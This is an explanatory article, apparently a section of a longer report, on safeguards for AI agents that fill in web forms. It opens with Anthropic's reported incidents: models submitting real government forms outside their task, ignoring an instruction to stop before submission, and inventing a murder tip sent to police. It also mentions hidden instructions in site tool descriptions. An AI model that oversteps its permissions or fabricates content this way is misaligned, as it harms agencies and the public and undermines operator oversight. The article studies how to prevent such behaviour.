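On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites during its testing. According to *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the cases in the report had "minimal real-world impact", and some involved sites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of its test transcripts that began in July.

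In one test, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the agency's actual website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

In another test, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to stop before the final submission. The model submitted the form several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

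The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic model had sent it 20 incomplete applications for nonimmigrant (temporary) visas. The department processed none of them. Anthropic does not name the agency behind the practice form, so the visa applications may or may not be part of the same incident.

News outlets disagree about when the model sent the 20 visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates the single application to May 2026 and the 19 to August 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which lists the Washington Post among its sources, gives the same order. August 2026 is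 therefore the better-supported date for the 19, though not certain.

In the fourth case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and it wrote in the form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank and sent the tip.

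The police site's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department's reply, which called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the police received a false tip either way. It is less clear whether the tip broke the law. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to have information for the police, but the law refers to "a person", as Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out, and no person had written or approved the tip. Ines is in a different position, because she asked for the application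 and the declaration carries her name.

### The official response

The White House responded on the day of the disclosure through the Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The unit described Anthropic's incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". PJ Media notes that the unit's statement did not specify a penalty for companies that fail to report.

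Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. It had previously done this only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* adds that the company has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline.

### Broken controls were not the cause

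The research model acted on a site outside its task, and the model in the police case invented the content. One of the incidents began when the practice form failed to load, but the harm came from what the model did next. Nothing in these accounts indicates that a date picker, menu or hidden value caused any of the submissions.

The Haiku 4.5 case most resembles the problems on Ines's form. The model apparently tried to follow the instruction but misjudged which click would take effect. An agent that highlights two days in a calendar and never presses Apply makes the opposite mistake of treating a draft as final.

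The cases also provide little evidence of how often agents do this. Anthropic repeats each test task hundreds or thousands of times to catch rare behaviour, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. Without the total number of runs that reached a live form, 20 visa applications could reflect a common fault or a very rare one. Repetition also makes a small fault in a task's design more harmful, because every run can send another form.

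### Wrong entries in ordinary use

Wrong data also reaches real records when an agent does what its user asked. Google offers Auto Browse, an agent built into Chrome, for chores such as filling out online forms and submitting expense reports, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*.

In *We let Chrome's Auto Browse agent surf the web for us* (February 2026), an Ars Technica reporter tested the agent on everyday tasks. One was to collect the contact details of public-relations (PR) staff from Gmail in a spreadsheet. A search for "PR" would have turned up dozens of emails, but the agent tried to enter only two contacts. It entered them incorrectly, overwrote existing fields and put a date in a column with no label. Ars Technica scored the attempt 1 out of 10.

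The reporter could not check what the agent had found in Gmail, so could not tell whether it had misread the emails or mishandled the spreadsheet. A record of each value's source would have shown which had happened.

Overwriting a correct value is worse than entering a wrong one in an empty box, because the correct value is lost. Online spreadsheets typically have no Submit button and save each edit at once, so each edit is in effect a submission. Most keep earlier versions, so the damage can be undone if someone notices it. Forms that edit an existing record, such as a staff profile or a patient's address, carry the same risk and may keep no history that the user can see.

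This is one test of one product, which Google had only begun to release, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Permission limited to the task

The first safeguard is to give the agent a narrow permission before it opens the form. Ines can tell it, for example, to "submit one application to this fund, on this website, using the details in my profile". This limits the site, the action, the number of submissions and the information the agent may use.

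A harness can enforce part of this by loading only addresses on an approved list. OpenAI's documentation recommends running agents in an isolated environment and letting them connect only to approved addresses, according to *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Such a list would have stopped the research model from reaching the real government site, unless the practice copy was on the same site.

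A list of prohibited actions is weaker than a list of permitted ones. In the Philadelphia test, according to Centrum.cz, Anthropic had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and destructive actions. Submitting a form was not on the list, and Anthropic has acknowledged that the instructions were imprecise. When a list of permitted actions is incomplete, the agent has to ask about anything the author left out.

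Intelligibberish's *Chrome's Auto Browse Lets Google's AI Surf the Web for You* (2026) describes the User Alignment Critic, a second model that Google adds to Chrome to check whether the agent's planned actions match the user's request. Such a checker could notice that an agent asked to compare flights is about to buy one. It might have approved the police tip, because the agent had been asked to invent tasks and carry them out. It would also be unlikely to flag a false "No" on the grant form, because that answer is a plausible step in filling in the form, as Ines asked.

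OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions or misrepresent obstacles that kept them from finishing. The results only partly predict how agents behave in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models.

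A permission does not prevent mistakes within its limits. For example, an agent that is allowed to send one application to a particular fund can still send it with the wrong dates.

### A stop before the final button

The next safeguard is to have the user approve the submission. Google expects the user to confirm before its browser agent sends a message or a form, according to Centrum.cz. Google's guide for web developers recommends the same for forms with sensitive information, and Microsoft trained Fara-1.5 to ask for approval unless the user has already permitted the step.

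In Anthropic's test, Haiku 4.5 had an instruction to stop before submitting the form but still pressed the button, because it predicted that another page would follow. An instruction to the model is therefore not enough. It is more reliable for the harness to enforce the stop, for example by blocking clicks on any button that submits a form until the user approves. The harness also has to block the Enter key, which submits many forms from inside a text box.

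Even this can miss a submission, because a site may send its data from a script attached to an ordinary-looking element, and the harness cannot always recognise that element as the final button. The harness could instead hold outgoing requests, but forms also send many harmless ones, such as those that fetch place names or save a draft. Holding every request would stop the home-city field from working, while releasing every request would let the application go out too. The harness can ask the user whenever it cannot classify a request, but the user then has to answer more questions.

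An approval should also cover only the values the user saw. If Ines approves the form and the agent then returns to the first page to correct her city, the harness should cancel the approval and ask again.

The greatest weakness of user approval is that people approve forms without reading them. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 completed forms contain an error. If users read one form in five and notice 90% of the errors in the forms they read, they catch nine of the 50 and send the other 41. With the same approval button, users who read four forms in five catch 36 and send 14.

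Frequent requests probably push users towards the first case. If an agent asks before every click on Continue, Ines learns to click "Approve" just to dismiss the message. A single request before the final submission, shown with the answers, gives her a reason to check them. A developer can measure the effect by planting a wrong value in a test form and counting how many users notice it before they approve.

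Several commentators want a way to stop agents at any moment. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that, after Anthropic's disclosure, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. That helps if someone is watching before the agent submits the form, but shutting the agent down afterwards doesn't withdraw the application.

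### A list of fields, values and sources

What Ines sees at the stop determines what she can catch. A message such as "The application is ready. Submit?" gives her nothing to check. A useful list contains every field, the value the form holds and the source of that value:

| Field | Value in the form | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Previously funded? | No | None (preset answer) |
| Travel dates | 4–8 May 2027 | Ines's message: "4 to 9 May 2027" |
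| Declaration | Not ticked | Waiting for Ines |
| Name | Ines Duarte | Ines's profile |
| Country | Portugal | Ines's profile |
| Home city | Porto, Portugal | Ines's profile |
| Project summary | 212 words, beginning "This project…" | Ines's file, 212 words |

Ines can see both errors in the source column. The first row has no source, so nobody has answered the question, and the second row's value differs from its source. The doubtful rows come first because she may stop reading halfway down. The agent has left the declaration for her because she is the one declaring that the answers are true.

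Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that the agent draws on the user's preferences and previously shared details, which may be out of date. If the list dates each source, Ines can spot outdated details.

The harness should fill the second column by reading the form's values back after the last change. If the agent writes the list from memory, it can list 9 May when the form contains 8 May, and Ines would reasonably approve it.

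Even an accurate list of displayed values cannot reveal a wrong hidden place number or a field that the agent never found.

A source can be wrong too. If her profile contains an old surname, the value and the source match, and only Ines would know.

### Checking for a receipt

After clicking the submit button, the agent has to check whether the site accepted the form. A click that raises no error is weak evidence, because the page may have returned to the top with a red message beside an empty field. Better evidence is something the site produces only after accepting the form, such as a reference number, a confirmation email, or an entry under "My applications" marked "Submitted" instead of "Draft".

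The agent should copy the reference number exactly and save the page. If the receipt repeats the answers, the agent can compare them with the list that Ines approved. This comparison reveals values that the site's code changed during submission, which no earlier check could detect.

An ordinary receipt proves only that the form was delivered. The grants office would also send a reference number for an application with the wrong dates. Delivery doesn't mean that a person will read the form, either. Public sites filter out automated submissions in several ways, and one that Centrum.cz mentions is the honeypot, a field that people cannot see but programs may fill in. An agent that works from the DOM might fill in such a field on Ines's application. The site could then discard her genuine application as spam and still show her a thank-you page.

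For an important application, a status page in her account is therefore better evidence than a thank-you message, and a reply from the office is better still.

### Sending the form twice

If the connection times out after the agent presses Submit, the request may never have reached the office, or the office may have saved the application and only the reply was lost. The agent sees the same error in both cases, so submitting again may create a second application, while not doing so may leave the office with none.

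Let *r* be the probability that the first request arrived, *M* the cost of a missing application and *D* the cost of a duplicate. Sending again costs *rD* on average and not sending costs (1 − *r*)*M*, so sending again is better when:

$$r < \frac{M}{M + D}$$

If a missing application is nine times as bad as a duplicate, the agent should send again unless it is at least 90% sure that the first one arrived. The threshold is far lower for a purchase, where a duplicate means paying twice and a missing order takes a few minutes to place again. The agent should rarely have to decide with this much uncertainty, because it can first open the list of applications in Ines's account or look for an email, and then *r* is close to 0 or 1.

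Sites can prevent most duplicate submissions. When the page loads, the server adds a hidden value to the form that is unique to this application, for example `submission_id=8f3c`. If a second request arrives with the same value, the server returns the first receipt instead of creating a new record. This works when a person double-clicks or an agent presses the button again. It does not help if the agent opens a new copy of the form, because the new copy has a different value.

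Many sites also disable the button after the first click, which stops a double click but not a reload of the page.

An agent cannot know whether a site has such protection, so the harness should keep its own record of submissions. Before passing on a click on Submit, it can log the site, the form and the time outside the model's limited memory of its past actions. It can then refuse a second submission under the same permission unless the user agrees. This would have limited Haiku 4.5 to one unwanted submission instead of several. It would also apply to the agents that placed extra orders in tests after completing the first.

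The record of a submission has to survive a restart. Otherwise, if the agent crashes after the click and starts a new run with an empty history, it sees an unfinished task and a blank form, and may submit the form again. A limit on submissions per run also fails when an operator starts the same task many times, as Anthropic does in its evaluations.

### Correcting a form afterwards

The last safeguard is to correct a wrong submission, and its success depends mostly on how soon someone notices the error. Some sites let applicants edit or withdraw a form until the deadline. Otherwise Ines has to write to the office with the reference number, the wrong value and the right one. If she writes the same day, a clerk can probably change 8 May to 9 May, but once the committee has met, the correction may have no effect.

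The agent should not send the correction on its own. A corrected copy submitted as a new application looks like a duplicate, and the office might keep the older one. An agent that misread the dates the first time may misread them again.

Correcting a wrong submission depends on having a record of what the agent sent. Anthropic found the police tip only because it had kept the transcript and reread it, and by then the tip had been in the police system for ten weeks. According to Intelligibberish, Chrome keeps a work log where users can review each step of Auto Browse. However, a log of clicks is slow to read, and an entry for a click on Submit doesn't show which values were sent. If a copy of the approved list were saved with the receipt, Ines could find a wrong date in seconds.

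She still needs a reason to open it. The agent can give her one by sending the list again with the receipt and the last day the office accepts changes.

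## Changing the form or the agent's tools

An approval step stops a wrong date only if Ines notices it. Developers can also try to prevent the mistake by giving the agent better ways to operate forms or by changing the forms.

### Written procedures

In Guan and colleagues' tests, agents often failed because they did not know a step that a control required. A developer can supply the missing steps in a skill, a set of instructions that the agent loads when it needs them. In *VISUALSKILL*, Jiang, An and colleagues (2026) built skills for desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. Each skill has an index of topics, and the agent calls a tool that returns the text and pictures for one topic. The researchers generated the first version from the program's manual. AI agents then explored the running program and added screenshots and notes, partly on areas where earlier runs had failed.

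Claude Opus 4.6 attempted 177 tasks in eight groups. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.303 without a skill, 0.373 with a text-only skill and 0.456 with a skill that also had pictures. A skill that had pictures but only the manual's content scored 0.363, so exploration produced more than half of the gain. Some groups were small, and GIMP's score doubled because the agent solved two of its six tasks instead of one.

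Pictures helped the agent recognise icons and check that each step had worked. A skill for the grant form's calendar could include a picture of the field after someone presses Apply. The agent also has to consult the skill at the right moment. When Jiang, An and colleagues let the agent open the skill files directly instead of through the tool, it stopped looking at them after about the first 2% of a run. They wrote one skill per program, so their results do not show whether a skill for one library's calendar would help on every site that uses it.

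*WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) puts the procedures for dropdowns and forms in the harness's code. For a dropdown, the harness clicks the menu, finds the options by comparing the page before and after the click, prompts the model to pick one by number, and clicks it. For a form, the model first selects which fields to fill. The harness then prompts the model for each value in turn and enters it. Finally, the model reviews the completed form and either edits or submits it.

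The system, using an open model with 32 billion parameters, completed 70.9% of the tasks at the simplest level of WorkArena, the ServiceNow benchmark. A general-purpose harness reached 45.5% with GPT-4o and 79.1% with GPT-5. The system also summarises pages and remembers sites, so these scores do not isolate the effect of its form routine.

On the grant form, the routine could miss a box that appears only when the answer is Yes, because the model chooses the fields at the start. The model also approves its own work before submitting. Before any task, WebChallenger explores a site by clicking its distinct elements to learn what they do. On a live form these could include the Submit button, so an operator should have it explore a test copy.

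### Checking the target before every action

A procedure fails if the page changes between the agent's observation and its next action. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an interface that lets the model choose between code, the accessibility tree, and screenshots with mouse and keyboard. The harness finds an element in the tree again immediately before acting on it, and checks that it is the same element and still supports the action. If not, the harness sends no input and returns fresh information, and it never substitutes an element with a similar name.

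This check would stop an agent from typing Ines's summary into a grey placeholder that the page has already removed. The check on mouse clicks is weaker for web pages because it compares the arrangement of windows with that in the last screenshot. It would probably not detect a banner that pushes the form down inside the browser window.

An agent can also include waits in a batch. For example, it can tick a checkbox and continue only when the accessibility tree shows it as ticked. If the wait times out, the batch stops. The harness then reports what changed, so a new "Year of last grant" box should appear in the report if the tree includes it.

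The measured gains are moderate. On the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.4% of the available credit on average, 3.6 points more than it did with CUA Driver, a rival interface that offers the same three methods. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of the tasks, 3.8 points above its official result, at 20% lower cost. None of these benchmarks measures web forms separately.

Agents may also ignore the tools they have. In *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model could use either the screen or callable tools on 309 tasks. The tools could have helped with 230 of them, but the reasoning model used them on 55 and the non-reasoning model on 32. The reasoning model wrongly reported success on 67 tasks and the non-reasoning model on 102.

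### Labels, states and restyled menus

The simplest change a site can make is to give every control a correct name, role and state, which also helps people who use screen readers. The libraries in ComponentBench generally declare these properly, but Gemini 3 Flash with the accessibility tree still failed about one task in ten.

Sites can also replace custom controls with the browser's own. Developers often build custom dropdowns because they cannot make the ordinary menu match their design. They can style Chrome's newer menu after opting in with a line of CSS, `appearance: base-select`. It is still a real `<select>` element, so an agent can set it in one step. The menu should also show up in screenshots when open.

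A restyled menu works for the grant form's country field but not for its home city field, which requires searching thousands of places. It also doesn't provide a calendar for choosing a range of dates.

### Controls with functions an agent can call

*CI4A*, published in January 2026, keeps custom controls but adds functions to them. It covers 23 types of component in the Ant Design library. Each component registers with the page its current state, the functions an agent can call, and the limits on their inputs, such as a date format. The agent sets a date by calling `setValue` instead of clicking through a calendar. The page checks the input first and returns an error if it breaks a rule.

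The gain was clearest on menus with several levels, such as province, city and district. Accuracy rose from 74% to 100%, and the average number of steps fell from 4.2 to 1.1, because the agent could see every option without opening the menu.

The researchers also rebuilt pages from WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, with Ant Design and ran 182 tasks on them. Their agent completed 86.3%, compared with 70.3% for the best rival using the same model, GPT-5. On tasks that normally took more than ten steps, it completed 74.3%, while the rivals averaged 37.2%. But the rebuilt pages had a deeper accessibility tree, which may have made them harder for the rivals. The comparison also changed the agent as well as the interface. When both agents worked from text alone, the gap was only 6.1 points.

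The functions can also reintroduce an old fault, because if a component has no handler for a change, CI4A alters the component's internal state directly, which might not notify the rest of the site's code.

### Typed actions and WebMCP

Each of CI4A's functions operates a single control. A typed action performs a whole operation, such as searching for flights, taking named inputs of declared types and returning a structured result. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that websites publish such actions. An action can call the site's server or run a script that operates the page.

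They wrote actions for more than ten sites, and all of their 100-plus test tasks succeeded. This shows that agents can combine such actions well once someone has written them, but it is weaker evidence about how much upkeep the actions need. Their Google Maps example types each place and presses Enter, waits a fixed two seconds at a time, and finds the travel time using the site's internal class names. If Google renames those classes, the function can no longer read the travel time.

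WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a page declare actions, called tools, for agents to use. The page registers each tool with a name, a description and a schema that lists the inputs and their types. An agent in the browser reads the list of tools and calls one, which runs the page's own code in the user's signed-in session. According to Google Chrome (2026), developers can define tools in JavaScript or by annotating an ordinary HTML form.

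By late 2026, WebMCP was in use but not yet a standard:

- **Browsers:** Chrome has offered it since version 149 in an origin trial, in which registered sites can use an unfinished feature with real visitors. Chromestatus (2026), in *Intent to Experiment*, gives version 157 as the estimate for general release. On 5 November, the unofficial guide *WebMCP* still listed Chrome and Edge as being in trials.
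- **Sites:** Shopify has turned it on by default in its shops since 5 August, as Journal du Net's *Comment ouvrir votre site aux agents IA avec WebMCP* reports.
- **Agents:** OpenAI added support to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app on 25 August. In October, ChatGPT and Codex were the only mainstream agents with native support, according to Journal du Net.
- **Other browser makers:** Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* describes Mozilla as neutral and WebKit, the project behind Safari's engine, as opposed. The unofficial guide lists both positions as under discussion.

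The interface has also kept changing. Nabors (2026) notes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that the developers removed several functions during the year and moved the whole interface to a different browser object, so early adopters had to revise their code.

### The home city through a typed interface

Suppose the grants office adds two WebMCP tools. One, `find_places`, searches for a place by name. The other sets the field:

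```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "set_home_city",
  description: "Set the home city. Get place_id from find_places.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { place_id: { type: "integer" } },
    required: ["place_id"]
  },
  async execute({ place_id }) {
    const p = await chooseCity(place_id);
    return { content: [{ type: "text",
      text: `Home city: ${p.name}, ${p.country}` }] };
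  }
});
```

Here `chooseCity` stands for the code that already runs when someone clicks a suggestion. The agent calls `find_places` with "Porto" and receives three places, each with its number and country. It then calls `set_home_city` with 7714, and the page stores the number, updates the box and returns "Home city: Porto, Portugal".

| Mistake on the ordinary form | With the two tools |
|---|---|
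| The list does not open, or the agent looks before it has loaded | Gone, if `find_places` waits for the server |
| The agent types "Porto" and chooses nothing | Gone, because the tool accepts only a number |
| The box shows one city and the form stores another | Gone, if the tool runs the same code as a click |
| The agent chooses the Porto in Corsica | Remains, because 2291 is also a valid number |
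| The agent takes an old city from Ines's profile | Remains |
| The agent invents an answer | Remains |
| The agent submits without permission | Remains |

A similar tool for the travel dates would remove the Apply step. A schema that required year, month and day in that order would also prevent confusion between 4 May and 5 April. But the tool would still accept 8 May as the last day of the trip.

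A strict schema can even lead an agent to make up an answer. If a tool requires true or false for "Previously funded?", an agent that doesn't know about Ines's 2023 grant cannot call it without guessing. The office can avoid this by accepting "unknown" as a third value and having the page ask Ines.

Typed tools do not determine who may submit the form either. A tool that fills in and sends the application in one call would skip the review page, where Ines might have caught a mistake. Shopify's checkout tool takes the shopper to the checkout but does not complete the purchase, and the grants office's tool could similarly stop at the review page.

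The WebMCP draft also includes a function that asks the user for input while a tool runs, though Google Chrome (2026) notes that developers are still discussing how to manage consent. Because the site decides whether to use that function, the agent needs its own check. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user approved the task earlier. Instructions from a site cannot replace that confirmation.

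### When the tool and the visible form differ

A tool's name may not make its effect clear. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a set of Microsoft slides, Huang (2025) gives the example of a tool called `finalizeCart`, which might open the cart for review or complete the purchase.

The tool can also become outdated. If the grants office adds a question to the visible form but forgets to update the tool, an agent that uses only the tool won't see the question. Chromestatus lists duplicated functionality as a risk of WebMCP. Annotating the existing form reduces this risk because the tool and the form then share the same fields. However, according to the unofficial guide, the specification so far defines only the JavaScript method.

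OpenAI warns that a site's tools can offer functions that the page does not, and a malicious site can hide instructions to the agent in a tool's description. The site's owner may not have written the tools. Shopify, for example, supplies the same ones to all its shops. After using a tool, an agent should therefore read the visible form back and show Ines those values before submitting anything.

ChatGPT does not support tools from embedded content, so it would still have to click through a form that another company hosts in a frame.

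In its review *Incubation* (2026), the W3C TAG, which examines proposed web features for W3C, asks whether the accessibility tree could carry this information instead of WebMCP. That could help screen-reader users as well as agents. But sites might then write ARIA descriptions for agents, which would make the descriptions less useful to people.

### Who would make the changes

A site's owner pays for these changes, while much of the benefit goes to people who use agents. Web developers have been able to label form fields for decades, yet about a third of the inputs on major home pages still lack a proper label. Supporting agents might increase a shop's sales, but a grants office might mainly get more applications to read.

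Evidence that might persuade site owners is also scarce. OpenAI and Google describe WebMCP as faster and more reliable than simulated clicks, but Search Engine Journal found no performance comparison in either company's official materials. It also found no figures for completed tasks or error rates from OpenAI or Shopify.

Platforms can solve part of this problem because one company's decision changes many sites. Shopify's merchants did not have to configure anything. If the hiring platform Greenhouse added a tool for its City field, agents that support WebMCP could set the city on many employers' application forms.

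These methods are hardest to apply to forms that an organisation built for itself. CI4A edited Ant Design's source code by hand, and it acknowledges that adapting each library this way is laborious. If the grants office wrote its own calendar, the work on Ant Design would not help, and there might be no manual to write a skill from.

For such sites, *CI4A* proposes as future work that the agent identify common types of control on the live page and add functions to them with a script. The script would have to work out where a calendar, for example, stores its dates. If it got this wrong, the calendar could show 9 May while the form still held 8 May.
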